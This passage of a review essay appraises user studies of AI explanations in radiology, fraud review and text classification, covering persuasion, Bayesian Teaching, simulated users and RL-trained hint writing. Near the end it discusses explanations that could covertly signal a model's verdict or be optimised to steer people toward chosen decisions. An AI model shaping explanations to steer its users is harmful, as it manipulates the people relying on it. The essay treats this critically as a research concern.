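This is weaker evidence against heatmaps than one would expect from the number of radiologists. Only three of the experiment's seven groups tested the effect of explanations. The other four all had explanations and differed in which video about the merits of AI they watched, if any. With an average of 13 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. The heatmaps also did not describe any model, because a senior radiologist had drawn them by hand. The experiment does show how strongly a wrong suggestion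 can affect radiologists even when they have looked at an explanation.

### Do examples work better than heatmaps?

Ud Din and colleagues conclude that examples have the most consistently positive results, but the studies behind this conclusion don't establish it. If they are right, hospitals have been buying the wrong kind of explanation. They plausibly suggest that examples do better because a clinician has to compare an example with the patient but can look at a heatmap passively.

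The reviewers consider Mertes, Huber and colleagues' *GANterfactual* (2022) the strongest study. Its 118 participants were online workers, and only eight reported any experience in health care, but the review counts all 118 among its 861 clinicians. Each participant saw 12 chest X-rays and one kind of explanation: LIME, a map from layer-wise relevance propagation, or a counterfactual X-ray generated by a neural network.

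People shown counterfactual X-rays were much better at predicting the classifier's output and were more satisfied with the explanations. They also trusted the AI more than people shown relevance maps did, but not significantly more than people shown LIME explanations, so Ud Din and colleagues are not quite right to report that counterfactuals did better on every measure. Mertes and colleagues note that the LIME group's trust may have been unjustified, because these participants trusted the AI about as much as the counterfactual group did but understood it less well.

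The prediction task may also have favoured counterfactuals. Participants could see the explanation while predicting, and a slider let them turn the original X-ray into the altered one. If the cloudy areas cleared, the classifier must have predicted "pneumonia", because a counterfactual changes the image towards the opposite diagnosis. A participant who noticed this could answer correctly without learning what the classifier would predict for a new X-ray. Participants also gave their own diagnoses, but Mertes and colleagues don't report whether explanations made these more accurate. They made the alterations strong to suit laypeople, and note that experts might find them exaggerated.

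The evidence on decisions comes from much smaller groups. In Cabitza, Natali and colleagues' *Never tell me the odds* (2024), 16 orthopaedists diagnosed X-rays, then diagnosed the same X-rays again after seeing similar cases. Ud Din and colleagues report that accuracy rose significantly, from 78.8% to 80.9%. But Cabitza and colleagues write in their abstract that the examples did not notably improve accuracy, although the doctors found them helpful and became more confident. Accuracy might have risen by the same two percentage points if the doctors had looked again without any examples.

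The other main result comes from a 2025 experiment in which Cabitza's group gave 10 clinicians explanations for and against a diagnosis. Ud Din and colleagues report that accuracy was higher than with a standard single prediction. This gives some support to Miller's proposal to give people evidence on both sides, but the experiment changed the whole interaction, so the gain may have nothing to do with the use of examples.

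There is also some evidence against examples, which Ud Din and colleagues discuss under attributions. In a study of six clinicians, prototypes and scores for clinical attributes increased confidence in wrong predictions as well as right ones. The studies on both sides had so few participants that the claim that examples improve diagnoses still needs testing, and hospitals should not base purchases on it.

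### Fraud analysts and the cost of a mistake

Outside medicine, two experiments with the same three fraud analysts had conflicting results. Both used real transactions from an online retailer and its existing model, which scores each purchase for its risk of fraud. The retailer automatically approves purchases with low scores and rejects those with high scores, and analysts review the rest. In 2021, Jesus and colleagues reported in *How Can I Choose an Explainer?* that explanations significantly improved the analysts' accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment under more realistic conditions and found no benefit.

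In the earlier experiment, half the purchases were fraudulent, compared with about 15% of those that analysts normally review. Analysts also had to approve or reject every purchase, although at work they can pass doubtful ones to a senior colleague. Amarasinghe and colleagues corrected both problems, increased the number of purchases in each condition to 500, and added explanations that highlighted random or obviously irrelevant features, such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp.

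They also replaced accuracy with a measure of money lost, which they call percent dollar regret:

regret = [ Σ over blocked legitimate purchases of (β + δλ)v + Σ over approved frauds of αv ] / Σ over all legitimate purchases of (1 + λ)v.

Here v is the value of a purchase. After consulting the analysts, the researchers set the chance of losing the sale after a wrongful block at β = 0.5 and the chance of losing the customer at δ = 0.1. They set the customer's expected future spending at λ = 3 times the value of the purchase, and the cost of approving a fraud at α = 3 times its value. Blocking a legitimate $100 purchase therefore costs $80 and approving a $100 fraud costs $300, but accuracy counts the two errors equally.

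| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate purchases blocked | Regret | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 9.5% | 79.2 s |
| Data and risk score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 8.9% | 51.3 s |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 9.7% | 67.3 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 10.0% | 65.6 s |
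| Data, score and LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 11.6% | 57.7 s |
| Data, score and random features | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 9.0% | 56.3 s |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 9.7% | 62.2 s |

(TreeInterpreter is another attribution method for models built from decision trees.)

The risk score raised accuracy by almost six points, a significant improvement, but hardly affected regret. Analysts who saw it blocked fewer legitimate customers, which is the less expensive kind of mistake, and caught about the same share of frauds. The score also saved time, mostly because analysts referred fewer purchases to a senior colleague, and the researchers counted each referral as ten minutes.

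The analysts had both their highest accuracy and their highest regret with LIME, because they blocked the fewest legitimate purchases but missed many frauds. Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. If half the cases had been fraud, and the analysts had caught the same share of frauds and blocked the same share of legitimate purchases, their accuracy would have been about 65% with LIME and 69% with the score alone, reversing the order. These differences between LIME and the score could be due to chance, but they show why a retailer shouldn't choose an explanation by its effect on accuracy in an artificial sample.

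But the new measure can't be the only reason the two experiments led to opposite conclusions about explanations, because no explanation method significantly changed accuracy either, compared with the score alone. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell whether the benefit found in 2021 depended on the equal mix of cases or the forced choice, or was a chance result.

Explanations did have two clear effects, neither of which helped the retailer. TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed the analysts by about 16 and 14 seconds per purchase, and explanations as a group made them more confident, with "I'm sure" ratings rising by over ten percentage points. The analysts always saw the score alone before the explanations, and TreeSHAP before the other methods, so practice or fatigue could have affected the comparison. The study also had only three participants, although they were all the analysts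 available for this work.

In interviews afterwards, the analysts asked Amarasinghe and colleagues for explanations that showed how the highlighted features related to past decisions, and for a screen that used the explanations to bring the relevant data forward. These requests support the argument that explanations should suit the user's task. But the analysts had felt more confident with explanations that did not help them, so designs based on their requests still need testing.

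### How explanations make wrong advice more convincing

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. This could be why explanations often increase trust without improving decisions.

Consider the cases in which a person's own judgement differs from the AI's, and suppose there are only two possible answers. Let q be the share of these cases in which the AI is right. If an explanation makes the person switch to the AI's answer more often, by an amount Δ_right when the AI is right and Δ_wrong when it is wrong, accuracy on these cases changes by

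q · Δ_right − (1 − q) · Δ_wrong.

An explanation that is merely persuasive raises both by the same amount Δ, and the change becomes Δ(2q − 1). Take 100 disagreements and an explanation that makes people switch in 20% more of them:

| Share of disagreements in which the AI is right | Change in correct decisions |
|---|---|
| 80% | +12 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 30% | −8 |

An explanation that persuades people to follow an AI more often, without helping them tell right advice from wrong, looks helpful with a good AI, useless with an average one and harmful with a bad one. If the AI in an experiment is much better than its users, any persuasive explanation can look like a success, even though telling users to follow the AI more often would have helped them just as much.

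Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues describe two ways this persuasion might work. People under time pressure may use an explanation selectively, to justify a decision they already favour. They may also take the presence of a sophisticated explanation as a sign that the AI is sound. In the fraud experiment, analysts were less confident with random or irrelevant features than with real explanations, so the plausibility of the highlighted features seems to have reassured them, not just the presence of an explanation.

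An explanation's plausibility helps users only if it is lower when the AI is wrong, which is sometimes the case. If a classifier reports a collapsed lung and its heatmap highlights a label in the corner of the X-ray, the radiologist has a good reason to reject the diagnosis. But if the classifier mistakes a fold of skin at the edge of the lung for a collapsed lung, the heatmap will highlight the place where she would expect to find one, and will mislead her even though it is faithful and easy to read. Examples can mislead her in the same way, since the nearest neighbours of that X-ray may all be genuine collapsed lungs.

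This is a problem for every view of how to design explanations. A more faithful method would produce the same heatmap of the skin fold, and adapting the heatmap to the radiologist's expectations might make it even more convincing. An interpretable model could produce the same reassuring evidence. An explanation can improve decisions only if it gives users information that they would not otherwise have noticed and that differs between the AI's correct and incorrect outputs.

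### A trial with the right comparisons

Ud Din and colleagues call for large, pre-registered trials at several hospitals that measure diagnostic accuracy and deliberately include wrong AI outputs. To isolate the effect of explanations, such a trial should randomly assign clinicians or cases to at least these conditions:

- no AI,
- the AI's output alone,
- the output with a heatmap,
- the output with similar cases, and
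- the output with a sham explanation, such as a heatmap from another patient.

The sham condition would show whether the content of an explanation matters or whether people just slow down when they have more to look at. Another condition could use explanations optimised for the decision. The heatmaps and examples should come from real classifiers, including one with a known shortcut such as relying on chest drains, because hand-drawn explanations may not fail in the same way as computed ones.

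Researchers should report accuracy separately for right and wrong advice, and choose the main outcome before the trial according to how much harm each kind of mistake does. For a collapsed lung, missing an untreated case should count far more than ordering an unnecessary second scan. Researchers should also include a realistic share of sick patients, or reweight the results to reflect that share.

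A trial of whether explanations reduce over-reliance would have to be much larger than most existing studies. Suppose clinicians are right 28% of the time when the advice is wrong, as in the mammography experiment, and a useful explanation would raise this to 38%. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 340 decisions with wrong advice in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the AI is wrong on 12% of cases, each condition needs roughly 2,900 decisions in total, and more because decisions by the same clinician are not independent. Researchers could reduce the number by including extra AI errors, but clinicians who notice frequent errors may become more suspicious of the advice than they would be at work.

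If clinicians made better decisions with heatmaps or examples than with either the AI's output alone or the sham explanation, particularly when the AI was wrong, hospitals would have a good reason to use these explanations without adapting them to each clinician. Otherwise, hospitals could still show clinicians the AI's output but would have no grounds for presenting the explanations as a safeguard.

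## Whether explanations built around a model of the user do better

If a radiologist and an engineer need different explanations, a program that models its user should do better than one that doesn't. Several research groups have built such programs, which add the user as an argument to the formula E(f, x, x₀, T). They represent the user with anything from a neural network to a statistical summary of thousands of human decisions. The best of these programs improved what people learned or decided. If users' needs differ, an explanation fitted to one kind of user should also work worse for another, but there is still almost no evidence that it does.

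### Choosing examples to teach a learner

Bayesian Teaching treats an explanation as material that a teacher picks for a pupil. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give the general rule:

P_T(x | Θ) = P_L(Θ | x) P(x) / Σ over x′ ∈ Ω of P_L(Θ | x′) P(x′).

Θ is what the user should come to understand, such as the label that a classifier gave an X-ray. Here x is a candidate explanation, not the input, and Ω is the set of all candidates. P(x) represents any prior preference among them, such as one for short explanations. P_L(Θ | x) is the learner model, the probability that someone who sees x will infer Θ. The teacher picks x with probability P_T, or takes the candidate with the highest P_T.

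Suppose there are three equally acceptable sets of example X-rays, and a learner would infer the classifier's label with probability 0.9 after seeing the first set, 0.6 after the second and 0.3 after the third. The teacher picks sets in proportion to these numbers, which add up to 1.8, so it picks them with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. For another learner the three numbers might be 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the teacher would then pick the sets with probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2.

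Yang, Folke and Shafto argue that every explanation method contains a learner model, if only implicitly. The learner in LIME can turn a list of weights into a straight boundary between two classes, while the learner in SHAP adds up scores. On this view, a user-agnostic method uses the same learner model for everyone, and confuses people who don't fit it. But a learner model may not resemble a real person, so the useful test is whether it predicts what people will infer from an explanation.

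### People who expect the classifier to agree with them

Yang, Vong and colleagues ran that test with 631 people in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021). Participants saw a photograph and predicted which of two labels, such as "barn" or "flagpole", a classifier had given it. The classifier was wrong on two-thirds of the photographs. Some participants saw no explanation, while others saw four training images the method had chosen and saliency maps.

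| Correct predictions of the classifier's label | No explanation | Chosen examples and saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| Classifier was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Classifier was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |

Without explanations, people mostly assumed that the classifier would label a photograph as they would, which the researchers call belief projection. The explanations made people more likely to expect mistakes, so they predicted the classifier's errors better and its correct answers worse. The overall gain therefore depends on how often the classifier was wrong. If both effects stayed the same size, the explanations would lower people's overall score whenever the classifier was right more than about 64% of the time, as most useful classifiers are.

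The model of the learner also contributed less than the main result suggests. Showing examples made no significant difference. Well-chosen examples did better than random ones, but only when the classifier was right. The saliency maps were what helped people anticipate the classifier's mistakes, and these maps are mathematically equivalent to RISE, which Petsiuk and colleagues designed without any model of a person.

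The learner was a neural network, a version of the classifier with a different final layer. Yang and colleagues defend this choice by showing that the same categories are hard for people and the network to tell apart. However, the learner's estimate of how helpful a set of examples would be was related to people's predictions when the classifier was right but not when it was wrong, which is when a user most needs help.

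### A neural network in the radiologist's place

In the pneumothorax study, Folke and colleagues used a learner that was even less like its users. It started with the classifier's estimate of the probability of a collapsed lung at each pixel, and learned from four example X-rays only the four numbers that turn those estimates into a diagnosis. Radiologists have years of training and don't fit thresholds to pixel probabilities. To choose the examples, the program drew 10,000 random sets of four X-rays and picked from those that would almost certainly lead the learner to the classifier's label.

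The eight participants predicted the classifier's output and decided whether they would certify the classifier for images like the one on the screen. They certified it in 46 of the 64 cases where it was right and 25 of the 64 where it was wrong. Adding the chosen examples to the heatmap made no reliable difference. Participants seem to have certified the classifier mainly when they agreed with its diagnosis, and they gave agreement as a reason for 16 of the 25 mistaken certifications. Eight people are too few to rule out that examples chosen by a learner model moderately help radiologists.

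### Simulated users that screen explanations before a study

Researchers may be able to use a model of the user to discard bad explanations, even if they can't use it to design good ones. This would reduce the cost of studies with people, since they could test only the most promising candidates. Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, describe a simple version called SimEvals. Researchers train a program to make the user's decision from everything the user would see, including the explanation. If the explanation doesn't help the program, it probably contains little that would help a person. SimEvals doesn't try to imitate how people think, but it found no benefit from standard explanations, which matched the fraud analysts' results.

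Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, tried to include some human limits. Their system, XAIsim2real, represents the user as a decision tree that asks at most two questions and learns a task from ten examples. It rounds numbers to one significant figure, and one version looks only at the two features with the largest scores, like someone short of time. The researchers gave it explanations that they had optimised for different properties:

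| Task | Explanations that the simulated user did best with |
|---|---|
| Detect whether a model used a forbidden feature | Faithful |
| Say whether changing the input would raise or lower the output | Stable |
| Predict the output | Faithful or sparse |
| Predict the output when short of time | Sparse |

The researchers then gave the same tasks to 156 people, who diagnosed imaginary aliens so that medical knowledge would not help them. Of the 17 differences between explanations that the simulation had predicted, 7 were significant and none went the other way. Among the top-scoring half of participants in each condition, 13 were significant. But selecting people by their scores can make chance differences look reliable, and each condition had only about ten people before this selection. None of the predicted differences under time pressure was significant for the whole group, so the study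 offers little support for giving a hurried radiologist a shorter explanation than an engineer who has a week.

The task about changing the input shows that a more accurate explanation can be less useful. The model's output followed a general trend with small ripples on top. A locally faithful explanation described the ripple at one point, whereas a stable one described the trend, which mattered more for the changes people had to judge. The stable, less faithful explanation therefore helped the top half of participants more, but the difference was not significant in the whole group.

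### How people read attribution scores

Instead of assuming how people reason, one can ask them. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, had 20 students think aloud while they used attributions to predict a model's output. The researchers turned the strategies they heard into a cognitive model, which predicts by recalling earlier cases. A remembered case x′ influences the prediction for a new case x according to

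S(x, x′) = exp(−α d(x, x′) + A), where A = −λ ln Δt.

Here d is the distance between the two cases, α is how much resemblance matters, Δt is the time since the person saw x′, and λ is the rate of forgetting. With the standard value of λ = 0.5, a case seen four times as long ago counts half as much. Cases whose A is too low are forgotten completely.

The researchers fitted the model to data from 335 online participants. Nearly everyone who saw scores with plus and minus signs used the sensible strategy of roughly adding them up. When the explanation gave only positive scores, strategies varied far more. In 22% to 35% of those sessions, depending on the dataset, the best-fitting strategy ignored the explanation. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that saliency methods that discard negative values may be harder to interpret for the same reason. Grad-CAM is one such method, and a developer could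 restore its negative values for everyone without knowing anything about individual users.

CoAX matched people's answers more closely than three standard machine-learning models. For signed attributions, its average error (negative log-likelihood) was 0.31, compared with 0.43 for the best alternative. That advantage disappeared under a measure that penalises extra parameters. The researchers also estimated CoAX's parameters from the same participants' answers, so the close match does not yet show that it can predict a new group's answers. They warn that developers who optimise explanations for a simulated user could neglect whatever the simulation leaves out, such as trust, and they still want conclusions to rest on studies with people.

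### Explanations that anticipate a mistake

A user model could also help an explanation address the alternative the user has in mind. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, asked 628 online participants to choose the best exercise for fictional people, such as Natalie, a 62-year-old who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommended pilates for her. A second model, trained on other people's unaided choices, predicted that many people would choose resistance training. The resulting explanation was that resistance training might build more muscle but pilates was better for flexibility. An ordinary, one-sided explanation listed only the reasons for pilates.

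Participants made 14 choices with the AI's help, with five unaided choices before and after to measure what they had learned.

| Kind of help | Correct choices afterwards, without help | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a predicted mistake | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random alternative | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the person's own answer | 43% | 59% |

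People learned significantly more when the explanation addressed a mistake they were likely to make than when it was one-sided. The comparison with no AI is less reliable, because the researchers excluded people who scored below 20% with the AI's help but not those who scored below 20% without it.

Predicting the mistake may have made the difference, since a random alternative did hardly better than a one-sided explanation. But the gap between the predicted and random alternatives could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The system used one model of the average person to guess what most people would say. Responding to each participant's actual answer instead produced no more learning, though the comparison isn't quite fair, because those participants got the explanation only after they had committed to an answer.

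Contrastive explanations did not make people better at resisting bad advice. People were right 56% of the time with the predicted contrast and 58% with one-sided explanations, and followed wrong recommendations equally often with both. When the AI was wrong, the contrastive explanation compared its recommendation with another wrong answer, which could make the recommendation look better than it was. Across all the groups with AI, people got 14% of the cases right when the AI was wrong, compared with 29% for people without AI. Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggest showing such explanations only when the AI is confident. Their results support using a model of common mistakes to teach a task, but not to protect people from a classifier's errors.

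### Help that does not explain the model

In another experiment, a method designed for the task did better than standard explanations, even though it didn't use a simulated user. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching*, wanted to help conference organisers find reviewers for submitted papers. A model scores how well each candidate's past work matches a paper, but organisers still have to choose. Because organisers' time is limited, 271 online workers did a similar task instead, using the model's scores to help match a summary to one of three news articles.

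The highest-scoring article was always correct on easy questions but correct only a third of the time on hard ones, no better than guessing. Some participants also saw highlights in the articles:

- SHAP highlighted the words that affected the score, and people became less accurate than with the score alone.
- A program that highlighted sentences for a general summary made people both slower and less accurate.
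- Two methods that the researchers designed for the task highlighted details similar to those in the summary, and made people faster and more accurate.

An overwhelming majority in every group thought the highlights were helpful, including the groups they harmed.

The researchers designed the task with Nihar Shah, an expert on peer review. Chen and Talwalkar, who worked on the project, stress that the winning approach points out matching passages in the two texts and does not explain the model. That is probably why it helped. The scores were uninformative on the hard questions, so even a perfect explanation of them would have told people little about which article was right. In one example, SHAP failed to clearly highlight a mention of rising river levels, the one detail that set the correct article apart.

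This result supports designing explanations for the end task, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that each user needs a different explanation. Everyone in the successful groups received highlights from a fixed method, whatever they knew or found difficult. The participants were online workers matching news stories, so the method still needs to be tested with real conference organisers.

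### Rewarding explanations for good decisions

A direct way to build explanations around users is to record their decisions and train a language model to write explanations that improve those decisions. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this for the difficult task of judging whether a person or an AI wrote a short social-media post. The human posts came from Reddit and predated ChatGPT, and a language model rewrote each one to make the AI version. The explanations listed hints about what to look for, without a verdict.

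The researchers collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers, who saw hints written by three commercial language models. The volunteers were right only 51.3% of the time. The researchers then trained a simulator to predict the probability that a person would answer "AI" for a given post and set of hints. It correctly predicted 71.0% of decisions in new cases, compared with 60.8% without the hints, which shows that it had learned something about how the hints affect people. Even a simulator that always predicted the majority answer would reach only about 73%, because people disagree.

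Next, they used reinforcement learning to train Qwen 3.6, an open language model, to write better hints. For each post the model wrote eight sets, and the simulator estimated q, the probability that a person who read them would answer correctly. The reward was

r = max(1 + log q, −5),

with small deductions for length and for drifting too far from the original model. Hints that give people an even chance of being right earn 0.31, hints that make 90% of people right earn 0.89, and hints that make only 10% right earn −1.30. The logarithm therefore punishes hints that lead nearly everyone to the wrong answer.

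Finally, 693 volunteers made 7,455 decisions with hints from models trained in four ways. The figures are estimates adjusted for differences between people and between posts.

| What the training rewarded | All posts | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions by simulated people, based on real human decisions | 63.7% | 66.6% | 60.7% |
| The same, but based on a language model playing the part of a person | 55.1% | 61.8% | 48.2% |
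| The model's own success at telling the posts apart | 54.6% | 61.0% | 48.1% |
| Hints that an AI judge preferred | 51.0% | 57.6% | 44.3% |

The difference between the first two rows is the best evidence in this section that an accurate model of people matters, since the two methods differed only in whose decisions the simulator learned from. The language model was a poor stand-in for people because it recognised 76.4% of the posts correctly when it played a participant, far more than real people did. Its decisions were therefore no guide to which hints help someone who lacks its abilities.

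But the trial has important gaps. No group judged the posts without hints, so nobody knows how much even the best hints helped. Group sizes ranged from 119 to 230, a much wider spread than equal random assignment would normally produce. Shu and colleagues don't explain the imbalance, and if more people dropped out of some groups than others, the comparison could be biased. The participants were unpaid members of the public with little at stake, so the result may not carry over to doctors or fraud analysts.

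Hints may also be the wrong kind of help here. The model in the third row was right on 85.7% of test posts, but people who read its hints were right only 54.6% of the time. Always accepting the model's verdict would have been more accurate than any group in the trial. Shu and colleagues left out the verdict to discourage people from copying it, but a trial of decision support should include showing the verdict as a comparison.

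### Informing people or steering them

Shu and colleagues rewarded correct decisions and did not check in training whether the hints reflected how the model itself judged the post. They acknowledge that explanations may not be faithful to a model's reasoning. In one of their examples, an AI-written post contained the phrase "pumped but pretty nervous". A hint could accurately describe this as a neatly balanced contrast, which suggests an AI, or as informal emotional language, which suggests a person. In the first round of data, people recognised 65.3% of AI-written posts when the hints stressed features they associate with AI, but only 37.3% when the hints stressed features they associate with human writing.

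A model trained this way could therefore learn to signal its verdict through its word choice. That would improve people's decisions whenever the verdict was right, without teaching them to judge posts themselves. The reward uses the correct answer during training, but in use the model has only its own judgement. If it mistakes a human post for an AI's, its hints will probably lead the reader to the same mistake. Shu and colleagues don't report how people did on the posts the model misjudged, so it's unclear from the trial whether the hints increase over-reliance.

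The method would also lead people towards any chosen decision, correct or not, if a designer replaced the reward with the simulated probability that people make that decision. This would work better with a more accurate model of the user. Shu and colleagues describe earlier systems that steer people in this way. Fukuchi and Yamada (2024) selected explanations to encourage agreement with an AI's recommendations, and Li and Yin (2024) altered feature attributions to lead people towards targeted decisions.

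The main dilemma for explanations built around a user is that an explanation optimised only for its effect on people may stop describing the model, but insisting on an accurate description may weaken that effect. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary highlighter, which improved decisions by marking meaningless words, is an extreme case of the first problem.

Bayesian Teaching avoids part of the dilemma because it uses real cases to teach the classifier's actual output, even when that output is wrong. This suits an engineer who wants to know what the classifier will do. But the formula measures only whether the learner arrives at the classifier's label, not whether the learner does so for the right reason, so a radiologist could still think the classifier relies on the lung when it relies on chest drains.

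A better compromise would be to generate several explanations that pass a test of faithfulness, and use the model of the user only to choose among them. For the classifier that relies on chest drains, every explanation would have to mention the drain, but the program could choose the wording or comparison most likely to make a particular reader notice it. This would work only as well as the test, which should include rerunning the classifier on edited X-rays rather than relying on computed scores alone.

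### Swapping the user models

Researchers could test whether a model of the user improves explanations by building one explanation system from radiologists' decisions and another from engineers', then giving half of each profession the system built for the other. If radiologists did as well with the engineers' system as with their own, the benefit would come from careful optimisation, not from fitting the user. The same design could compare a model of one radiologist with a model of the average radiologist.

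The trial would need a group that sees the best user-agnostic explanation, as well as the usual group that sees only the model's output. Each profession should do its own task, since a user model that works only when everyone makes the same decision would not support the argument. Telling 64% accuracy from 60% would take at least 2,300 decisions per group. That is close to the size of the largest group in Shu and colleagues' trial, but far more than most studies have obtained from doctors.

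Cases where the model is wrong would show whether explanations inform people or merely steer them, since people who are merely steered will repeat the model's mistakes. A later test without explanations would show whether people had learned to make the decision themselves.
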